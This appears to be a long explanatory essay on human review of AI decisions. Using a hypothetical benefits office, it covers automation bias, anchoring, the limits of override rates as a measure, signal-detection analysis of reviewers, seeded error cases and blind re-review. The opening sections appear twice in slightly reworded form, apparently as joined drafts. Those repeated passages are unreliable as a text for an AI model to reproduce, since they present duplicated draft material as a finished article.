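# Human review of AI decisions: override rates, anchoring and escalation

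## The reviewer's task and the ways it goes wrong

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system recommends what to do in a particular case and a person looks at the recommendation before it takes effect. Welfare agencies use it for benefit claims, banks for credit applications, hospitals for scans and employers for job applicants. Some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges organisations to have people oversee high-risk systems. The reviewer is meant to catch the system's mistakes, but it is hard to tell whether this happens, because a reviewer who checks no files can leave much the same record of approvals as one who checks every file.

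### One case, from arrival to decision

Imagine a benefits office whose AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a week on claims for income support. Fifty of them (5%) are wrong, but nobody in the office knows which. A recommendation is wrong if an official who knew all the facts and applied the rules properly would have decided otherwise.

A claim comes in with a form, some payslips and a bank statement. The AI system recommends a grant, a refusal or a weekly amount, perhaps with a confidence score and a few lines of explanation. The recommendation goes to a reviewer, who can accept it, change it or pass the case on. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override, whether the reviewer reverses a refusal or only corrects the amount. Escalation means sending the case to someone with more authority, expertise or time. Once somebody has decided, the letter goes out and any payments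 start.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers the period before the letter goes out the most important one for oversight. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as the time when a person can still step in before harm occurs. It also gives an example close to the benefits office, in which a welfare system should detect claims that don't fit its criteria, such as those with income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, and transfer them to a person. The EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen automatically. A system may continue processing a case even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over.

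In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into four tasks: monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In the benefits office, that means comparing the recommendation with the file, judging whether a discrepancy matters, choosing what to do, and doing it. Any of these can fail while the others work. For example, the payslip that would expose the error may be in another database, or it may be on the screen but the reviewer may overlook or misread it.

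Even a reviewer who spots a wrong decision may be unable to change it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Acceptance is the hardest of the three actions to interpret. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a procedure that asks only for approval or rejection. He doesn't object to brief approvals as such, because a one-word "yes" can follow real deliberation, but the word alone doesn't show whether it did.

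### Approving each decision and supervising a running system

In the benefits office, nothing takes effect until a reviewer acts. Other organisations let the system run while a person watches, ready to step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first position a gate and the second a switch. If the reviewer goes home, claims pile up at a gate, whereas recommendations still take effect with a switch.

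The more common terms are "in the loop", for approving each decision, and "on the loop", for monitoring and intervening in exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. People in that last position can oversee large volumes of decisions but learn of harm to individuals late. Older scales of automation put a system that waits for approval only one step away from a system that acts unless someone vetoes it within a short time. Baum and Laux argue that this step gives the person a different kind of role, and I think they are right in substance.

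## The reviewer's task and the ways it goes wrong

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system recommends what to do in a particular case and a person looks at the recommendation before it takes effect. Welfare agencies use it for benefit claims, banks for credit applications, hospitals for scans and employers for job applicants. Some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The hope is that the reviewer will catch the system's mistakes, but it is hard to tell whether this happens, because a reviewer who checks every file and one who checks none can leave much the same record of approvals.

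### One case, from arrival to decision

A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system that makes 1,000 recommendations a week on claims for income support. Fifty of the recommendations are wrong, an error rate of 5%, but nobody in the office knows which fifty. A recommendation is "wrong" here if an official who knew all the facts and applied the rules properly would have decided otherwise.

A benefit claim arrives with a form, some payslips and a bank statement. An AI system recommends a grant, a refusal or a particular weekly amount, perhaps with a confidence score and a short explanation. A reviewer can then accept the recommendation, change it or escalate the case, which means sending it to someone with more authority, expertise or time. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an override, whether the reviewer reverses a refusal or only corrects the amount. Once someone has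 decided, the claimant gets a letter and any payments start.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, puts most weight on the period before the letter goes out. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes this as the window in which a person can still step in before harm occurs. In an example close to the benefits office, it says a welfare system should identify claims that don't fit its criteria, such as those where income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and transfer them to a person. The EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen by itself, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over.

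The reviewer has several tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. In the benefits office, that means comparing the recommendation with the file, judging whether a discrepancy matters, choosing what to do, and doing it. Any of these can fail while the others work. For example, the payslip that would expose the error may be in another database, or it may be on the screen but the reviewer overlooks or misreads it.

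A reviewer who gets all of that right may still be unable to act. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser could therefore spot a wrong category and still leave it in place.

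Acceptance is the hardest action to interpret. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a procedure that requires only approval or rejection. He doesn't object to brief approvals as such, because a one-word "yes" can follow real deliberation, but that "yes" looks the same as one given without thought.

### Approving each decision and supervising a running system

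In the benefits office, no decision takes effect until a reviewer acts. Other organisations let the system run and have a person watch it and step in if needed. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first position a gate and the second a switch. If the reviewer goes home, claims pile up at a gate, but with a switch the system's decisions still take effect.

The more familiar terms are "in the loop", for people who approve each decision, and "on the loop", for people who monitor the system and intervene in exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This approach can handle large volumes of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. An older scale of automation puts a system that waits for approval one step away from a system that allows a short time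 for a veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the kind of role the person has. A distracted reviewer who must approve each decision still has to click something, but a decision subject only to a veto goes ahead if the reviewer does nothing.

Baum and Laux also reserve the term "human oversight" for the switch. On their account, someone who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process, and clicking alone doesn't make them its overseer. One person can hold both roles, but the roles conflict because that person is expected to clear the queue and also to doubt what is in it.

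Approving every step is unworkable with AI agents, which carry out long tasks through many actions of their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is much easier to require human approval for a benefit claim, which involves one recommendation and one decision.

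### Four possible results

The recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (950 a week) | The correct decision stands | The review adds an error |
| AI is wrong (50 a week) | The error takes effect | The reviewer catches the error |

Escalated claims are added to the table once somebody decides them. In the bottom right cell, where the reviewer overrides a wrong answer, the new decision is always right if the only choices are grant and refuse, but if the decision is an amount, the reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another.

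The office's log shows which column a case belongs to, but not which row. Errors come to light unevenly through appeals, audits or later events, because claimants whom the office wrongly refuses have a reason to complain and those it overpays mostly don't.

Gaube and colleagues treat spotting errors as a signal-detection task, in which the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. The results depend on how well the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones and, separately, on how much evidence the reviewer wants before overriding one. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious without becoming better informed will catch more of the 50 bad recommendations but will also overturn more of the 950 good ones.

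### Automation bias, complacency and anchoring

A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation even when the evidence against it is in the file. Research on automation has several terms for this, which people often treat as interchangeable.

Automation bias is relying on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim because last month's income was over the limit, but a payslip shows that the excess was one-off back pay, which the rules disregard. A reviewer who follows this wrong recommendation makes an error of commission. A reviewer who never considers a disability supplement that the claimant qualifies for, because the system didn't flag it, makes an error of omission. Experiments with radiologists have found that expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias.

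Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Glancing at the output may be a sensible use of time if the system errs once in a million cases, but a reviewer who opens one file in fifty when one recommendation in twenty is wrong is checking too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

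Anchoring occurs when a value or answer that someone sees first draws their later judgement towards it. A colleague's guess can have this effect as well as an AI's recommendation, and anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks everything. Suppose the AI recommends 140 euros a week and the right amount is 95. The reviewer reads the whole file, finds the AI's figure too high and settles on 120. This is logged as an override, although the claimant still gets the wrong amount.

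Complacency is about how much the reviewer checks, automation bias about what the reviewer treats as evidence, and anchoring about where the reviewer's own reasoning starts. These categories overlap. A reviewer who skips the payslip because the AI is usually right is arguably showing both complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly studied those two separately before Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of both, based on attention. The distinctions still matter when an office chooses a remedy, because more time per case may help a complacent reviewer but do little for one whose estimate the AI's figure has already shifted.

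Pressure to process many cases can also lead reviewers to accept wrong decisions. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this to internal policies and targets that prioritised volume over accuracy.

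### Older lessons from control rooms

Most of these worries predate modern AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate. The operators then have to monitor the automatic system and, when it isn't working, take over or call someone more experienced.

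Automation leaves people badly prepared both to take over and to monitor. Manual skills fade without use. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Calling for help doesn't solve this, since a supervisor who is out of practice can't take over either. Monitoring is also hard to sustain. She cited vigilance research in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened. Making the operator keep a log doesn't fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

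Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the work well. If the computer takes more factors into account and applies its criteria more exactly than a person could, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this checking "an impossible task".

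A claims reviewer has more time than a reactor operator in an emergency, and can reopen the file, phone the claimant and redo the sum. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The loss of knowledge applies more directly to a claims office. An official who decided claims by hand for ten years knows what one-off back pay looks like on a payslip, but a recruit who has only ever approved recommendations may not. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents wear down their overseers' skills in the same way, though part of their evidence is early findings and users' own reports.

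### Relying too little

Bainbridge's operators mostly fail by missing things. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the opposite failure equal standing. They called overreliance on automation misuse, and its neglect or underuse disuse. (They also had a word, abuse, for managers and designers who automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine.)

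They found that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, and that false alarms often come from ignoring how rare the problem is. Suppose the benefits office adds a warning light for doubtful recommendations, and each week it comes on for 40 of the 50 wrong ones and for only 10% of the 950 correct ones, which is 95. The reviewers now see 135 warnings a week, and 95 of them, about 70%, are false. After a month, many people would start clicking past the light, including the 40 times a week when it was right.

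A reviewer can neglect good recommendations in the same way, and the harm is easy to underestimate because so many recommendations are correct. Without review, the office makes 50 wrong decisions a week. Suppose each claim is either granted or refused, and a reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors, leaving 20. If the reviewer also overturns 10 correct recommendations, the total is 30 wrong decisions. If the reviewer overturns 30, only about 3% of the correct recommendations, the total is back to 50. If the reviewer overturns 60, the total is 80, which is worse than having no review.

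Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equally bad, which they aren't. A wrongful refusal can leave someone without rent money, while a wrongful grant costs the office money it may later recover. An office could reasonably accept several wrongful grants to prevent one wrongful refusal, and so want its reviewers to overturn refusals on weaker evidence than they would need to overturn grants.

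## What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewed. It is easy to collect because the benefits office can count its overrides every week without knowing which recommendations were wrong. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives override frequency and the error detection rate as examples of oversight indicators. Very different detection rates can produce the same override rate, so an office that wants to know whether its review works needs the detection rate, which is much harder to get.

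### Two reviewers with the same rate

Some overrides correct the AI's errors and others overturn recommendations that were right. Let e be the AI's error rate. Let d be the reviewer's detection rate, the share of the wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f the wrong-override rate, the share of the correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 1,000·e are wrong, and the reviewer overrides a fraction d of them. The other 1,000·(1−e) are correct, and the reviewer overrides a fraction f of those. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives:

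override rate = e·d + (1−e)·f

Suppose two reviewers, Maria and Jonas, each handle 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Maria overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. Jonas overrides 22% of the wrong ones and 4% of the correct ones.

| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 50) | 30 | 11 |
| Correct recommendations overturned (of 950) | 19 | 38 |
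| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 39 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 39 | 77 |

The last row assumes that every claim is either granted or refused. Without any review there would be 50 wrong decisions, so Maria improves the results and Jonas makes them much worse. A manager who sees only the 4.9% can't tell them apart, and may find it reassuring that the figure is so close to the AI's error rate. Some organisations set a target range for the override rate, but any range that includes Maria's rate also includes Jonas's.

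Reviewers who performed very differently could produce the same figure. The 49 overrides could all be caught errors or all be mistakes. A reviewer who picked 49 claims at random and reversed them would catch two or three errors and overturn 46 or 47 correct recommendations.

Suppose the AI system improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong. Maria catches 6 of the 10 errors and overturns about 20 of the 990 correct recommendations, so her override rate falls to about 2.6%, although she is as good a reviewer as before. Jonas's rate falls only to about 4.2%, because most of his overrides were unrelated to the AI's errors. An office that treated a falling rate as a sign of complacency would send Maria for retraining, but not Jonas.

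The same fall can also be bad news. If the AI still makes 50 errors a week but Maria's attention slips and she catches only 7 of them, her rate again drops to 2.6%. The office needs to know the AI's error rate to tell which has happened.

Now that the AI has improved, Maria's review may also no longer be worth having. She leaves 4 errors in place and adds about 20, for a total of about 24 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if the AI decided alone. Her review could still be justified if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds, but the office can't assume that a reviewer who was useful last year is still useful with a better system.

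### What the rate does rule out

An office with a reasonable estimate of the AI's error rate can draw some conclusions from the override rate. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out which results are possible for a given override rate when each decision has two options. In their example, an AI system is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations. If the person accepts the 7 correct recommendations and overrides the 3 wrong ones, all 10 final decisions are right. If all 3 overrides fall on correct recommendations, only 4 are right. Final accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% at the same override rate.

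For the benefits office, with 50 errors and 49 overrides, the number of wrong decisions after review could be anything from 1 to 99. But more extreme override rates do settle something:

- If reviewers override only 20 recommendations, at least 30 of the 50 errors have got through, however well the reviewers chose.
- If they override more than 100, the review has added more errors than it removed, because at most 50 of the overrides can be right.

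Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general version of the upper limit. If reviewers override the AI at more than twice its error rate, accuracy is always lower than the AI would have achieved alone. Neither limit accounts for how serious each error is.

Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, gives two explanations for an override rate of zero: a flawless AI system or a person who isn't really checking. It considers the second more common and recommends reading the rate together with the typical time per decision. This is a sensible first check because it can reveal reviewers who accept everything in less time than it takes to open the payslips, but a reviewer who takes longer may still miss most of the errors.

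Schoeffer and colleagues also split the overrides in earlier experiments into right and wrong ones. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right about 67% of the time, and one group of participants overrode 14.1% of its recommendations. Of those 14.1 percentage points, 4.1 were corrections and 10 were mistakes. This gives a detection rate of about 13% and a wrong-override rate of about 15%, so these participants chose what to override slightly worse than chance. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and other colleagues, participants overrode about 40% of recommendations and were slightly more accurate than the AI, at 59.5% against 57.1%. Both systems were wrong far more often than the one in the benefits office, so these percentages don't apply there. Still, anyone who took a lower override rate as a sign of better-judged reliance on the AI would have ranked the two groups the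 wrong way round.

Final accuracy alone can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that an AI system could give with its recommendations, each raising people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people accept fewer recommendations but choose well which to accept. With the second, they accept 90% of the recommendations, and every override they make is a mistake. People in the second case do better only because they defer to a system that is right more often than they are, and they would be little use as a check on it.

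### What counts as an override

The formula assumes that the office's log records every departure from the AI's recommendation, and there are several ways for this to go wrong.

A silent edit is a correction that leaves no override in the log. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a claim because it has read a monthly income of 1,200 euros as 2,100. The reviewer fixes the figure and runs the system again. It now recommends approving the claim, and the reviewer accepts. The reviewer has caught an error, but the log contains only an acceptance. To count this case as an override, the office has to keep the first recommendation and compare it with the final decision.

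Partial changes cause a different problem, because an override rate doesn't show how large they are. In the earlier example, the AI recommends 140 euros a week instead of 95. One reviewer changes it to 95, another to 120, and a third rounds it to 139.50. If the office counts every change, each of them has made one override. If it counts only changes from grant to refusal or back, none of them has. Two offices with different rules for what counts therefore can't compare their rates. Recording both the AI's amount and the reviewer's is better than either count, because the office can then see how large the changes are and decide which ones matter.

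An override rate can also leave out escalated cases. A reviewer who suspects 30 errors and sends all of them to a senior colleague may appear to have overridden nothing.

Case mix can affect override rates more than skill does. If Maria works on simple claims, where the AI is wrong 2% of the time, her override rate is about 3.2%. If she moves to claims from self-employed people, where the AI is wrong 15% of the time, it rises to about 10.7%, even though she still catches the same share of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides the same share of its correct decisions. Comparing colleagues' override rates only makes sense if the office allocates claims at random or compares colleagues on the same type of claim.

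Some errors never reach a reviewer. A fraud-detection system may send people only the claims it flags, so they can overturn a false accusation but can't notice a fraud that the system let through. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. The authority wants to stop reviewers from trusting the selection blindly, but the random cases also give the organisation an idea of what the system misses.

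Logging overrides can change how often people make them. According to the Dutch authority, staff in the Polish employment offices had a handbook saying that the system recorded any change, including corrections to data. They rarely went against the algorithm, partly because they feared punishment for errors. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

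Offices still have reason to keep logs. The Dutch authority recommends counting overrides as a starting point for further investigation, but warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations to log the reasons for overrides too, which would help the benefits office separate a corrected typing error from a misapplied rule. However, if only overrides need a reason, accepting becomes the easier choice. Kovrr proposes asking for a brief reason in both cases. This is fairer to reviewers who disagree with the AI, although hurried reviewers will probably paste in the same phrase each time.

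### Skill and willingness to override

Even an office that knew d and f exactly would need to interpret them. Jonas might catch few errors because he can't recognise them or because he is reluctant to act on his doubts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

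Imagine that each recommendation strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and overrides everything that looks more suspicious than that. *Sensitivity*, which is written d′ and is different from the detection rate d, measures how far apart the wrong and the correct recommendations look to the reviewer. The *criterion*, c, measures where the reviewer draws the line. If both kinds of recommendation produce bell-shaped spreads of equal width, then:

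d′ = z(d) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(d) + z(f)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer overrides correct recommendations at the same rate as wrong ones. A higher criterion means the reviewer wants more evidence before overriding.

Maria's sensitivity is about 2.3 and her criterion about 0.9. Jonas's sensitivity is about 1.0 and his criterion about 1.3. He is somewhat more reluctant to override than she is, but his main problem is that he is much worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. If he were encouraged to speak up, he would catch more errors but overturn even more recommendations that were correct.

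Maria could also change her criterion without getting better or worse at recognising errors. The table shows what would happen if her sensitivity stayed at 2.3.

| Maria's criterion | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (1.4) | 21 | 6 | 2.7% | 35 |
| Current (0.9) | 30 | 19 | 4.9% | 39 |
| Lenient (0.1) | 42 | 95 | 13.7% | 103 |

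The reviewer's override rate varies fivefold with no change in her skill. The strict criterion gives the fewest wrong decisions, but she catches twice as many of the AI's errors with the lenient one, so the best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

There is a formula for this choice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives it for people who check AI-assisted work for mistakes. The paper's rule, in terms of the benefits office, is to override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one, where

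β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes when the AI is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

When the AI is right, the stakes are the benefit of accepting its recommendation plus the harm of overturning it. When it is wrong, the stakes are the benefit of catching the error plus the harm of missing it. With 950 correct recommendations, 50 wrong ones and equal stakes, β is 19. If the stakes are ten times as high when the AI is wrong, β falls to 1.9, and the reviewer should override on much weaker evidence. Maria's current criterion corresponds to a β of about 8, which would be best if the stakes were a little over twice as high when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

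If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, β rises to 99 with equal stakes, so a reviewer should want much stronger evidence before overriding. A good reviewer's override rate should therefore fall by a larger proportion than the AI's error rate, which may look like complacency to an observer.

An AI's recommendation can also move the criterion without changing how accurate people are. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working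 alone. The group with only tools did not differ significantly from the people working alone.

The criterion in this experiment concerns the puzzle, not whether to override the AI, and the participants were not professional reviewers. Even so, a similar shift in a benefits office could mean more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants with the same overall accuracy. Knowing more about the task improved participants' sensitivity but had no effect on their criterion.

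An office that sees a change in accuracy therefore needs to know what caused it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers of recommendations, points out that better discrimination and greater suspicion have opposite implications for design. Low sensitivity in human reviewers isn't always due to a lack of skill, and training won't help Jonas if the payslip is in a database he can't open.

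### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to put errors in the queue on purpose. In a seeded case, the office prepares a claim, attaches a recommendation it knows is wrong, and sees whether the reviewer overrides it. The Dutch authority and the ICO both call this practice "mystery shopping". The EDPS checklist includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond.

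To estimate a detection rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an office needs roughly 1.96² × p(1−p) ÷ m² seeded cases. For a rate near 80%, that is 62 cases for a margin of 10 percentage points and about 246 for a margin of 5 points. The benefits office could plant 5 cases a week and reach 62 in about three months, but this would only give an average for the whole team. If it has ten reviewers and wants a figure for each of them in the same period, it needs 620 cases, or about 48 a week, which is almost as many planted errors as real ones.

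A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching n in a row is (1−m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for m of about 3 ÷ n. A reviewer who has caught all 30 seeded cases could therefore still be missing one error in ten, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 catches without a miss. A perfect score also makes sensitivity infinite in the formula above. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual correction, which is to add half a case to the catches and one to the total, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

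If the office seeds only errors, a reviewer who overrides everything gets a perfect score. The office also has to know how often its reviewers overturn correct recommendations. It could seed correct cases too, but wrong overrides are usually so rare that it would need hundreds of these cases to measure how often they happen. Checking the overrides that reviewers make on real cases takes less work.

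### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have seeded cases for many years. In threat image projection, the X-ray system inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise never see one or find out how good they are at detecting them. The system gives frequent feedback and records each screener's detection rate. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

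In several studies, screeners detected an average of about 80% to 90% of these images, but some of the images are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others looked fine but showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those of bags and suitcases.

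Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find, but they still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because people who do better on the projected images also do better on a certification test. A benefits office should probably treat its own results the same way. A reviewer who catches 50% of the seeded cases is likely to be worse than one who catches 90%, but neither figure reliably estimates the share of real errors a reviewer catches.

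### Problems with planted cases

Fake claims, like fake guns, can be recognisable. An invented claimant may have no earlier correspondence, a suspiciously round salary or a case number out of sequence. A careful reviewer may also expose the fake, for example by phoning the employer and finding that it doesn't exist. The office can avoid some of this by reusing old claims that the AI got wrong, with the personal details changed. But it only knows about the errors somebody found, which are likely to be easier to spot than the rest. Seeded cases also need a clear right answer, so they leave out borderline claims on which competent officials disagree. Each of these problems tends to make the measured detection rate too high.

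The frequency of seeded cases also affects the result. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and airports use projected threats partly to counteract this. If the benefits office plants 50 errors in one week, its reviewers face twice the usual number and may look harder than they normally do, so the result doesn't describe the months without planted cases. A permanent programme at a low rate avoids this because planted cases become part of normal work. Reviewers who keep meeting planted errors may still become suspicious of everything and overturn more correct recommendations, so the office should also track its wrong-override rate.

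A seeded case can also do real harm if the reviewer's decision on it takes effect. An airport screener who misses a projected image of a gun lets no real weapon through, but a benefits reviewer who accepts a planted refusal may trigger a real letter. If the office planted the error in a real person's file, that person may lose a month's income because of a test. The EDPS checklist accepts seeded cases only where they don't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. In practice, the office has to invent claimants and stop reviewers' decisions on them from triggering letters or payments, and it has to test that safeguard before it seeds the first case. It also has to keep seeded cases out of its official statistics and out of any data it uses to retrain the AI, which may otherwise learn from the planted errors.

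Finally, reviewers may see seeding as a trap. The office can tell them that some cases are planted, without saying which, and explain how it will use the results. The Polish example suggests that this explanation matters. Reviewers have a reason to override anything that looks like a test if they expect punishment for every miss, and a reason to accept the AI's decision if they expect trouble for every override.

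### Checking real decisions again

Instead of planting errors, the office can look for real ones with a blind second review. It takes a random sample of claims that reviewers have accepted and gives them to another official, who decides each one without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Seeing either could draw the second official towards the same wrong answer.

If the office also has someone re-examine the overrides, it can calculate every term in the formula. In Maria's week, a second review of her 49 overrides would find that 30 were right and 19 were wrong. Suppose a sample of her 951 accepted claims shows that about 2.1% are wrong, or about 20 in total. The AI therefore made 30 + 20 = 50 errors, and Maria caught 30 of them, a detection rate of 60%. She overturned 19 of the 950 correct recommendations, or 2%.

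Missed errors are rare among accepted claims, so a second review of a sample finds few of them. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate and advises including both positive and negative outcomes. At that rate, the office would review about 95 of Maria's accepted claims a week and find about 2 errors, compared with about 4 for Jonas. In a single week, that difference could be luck, and it would take about two months for the gap to become reasonably clear. Seeding needs far fewer cases because every planted case is an error, but a second review finds the errors that the AI actually makes.

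The second official also makes mistakes. If that official wrongly decides 2% of the claims, a weekly sample of 95 will contain about 2 false alarms, as many as the real errors Maria missed, so a third person has to settle the disagreements. That person still won't catch errors that both officials make, or errors that aren't visible in the file, such as a second job the claimant never mentioned. Appeals and later checks against tax records can find some of those.

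The office may also want to know why a reviewer misses errors. Both the EDPS checklist and the Dutch authority suggest occasionally having reviewers decide cases without the AI. If Jonas decides such claims well on his own but misses similar errors when he sees the AI's recommendation, his problem is how he uses the AI. If he does badly both with and without the AI, he probably needs training in the benefit rules.

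All of this takes staff time, and many organisations will prefer a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of whether reviewers detect errors. A checklist can show that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists, but an organisation can tick every box and still have reviewers who catch nothing. Tests provide better evidence, but they are expensive, need expertise in running studies and may not carry over from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example whether to do so after every AI update or change of staff. The paper suggests combining the approaches, using tests where a checklist leaves doubt. For the benefits office, a few seeded cases a week and a small blind sample would be a reasonable start, as long as nobody draws strong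 conclusions from the first month's figures.

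## Override rates in practice and how target ranges are set

Published override rates range from under 1% to over 90%, and most concern rule-based software older than today's AI systems. None can serve as a benchmark for a claims office, but the reasons they differ are useful to anyone setting a target range.

### Measured rates by field

Researchers have long studied overrides in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as two drugs that interact badly. A doctor who goes ahead anyway overrides the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision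 Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 6,551 overrides of 7,098 such alerts (92%) at one Saudi hospital in 2020.

A smaller meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), gives a pooled rate of 90%. It attributes practically all the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance, so the average doesn't describe any particular hospital. It also puts the prevalence of alerts at 13%. The absence of an alert is in effect a recommendation to go ahead, so the override rate is much lower when measured across all prescriptions. If 13 prescriptions in 100 set off an alert and doctors override 90% of the alerts, they go against the software on only about 12 prescriptions in 100.

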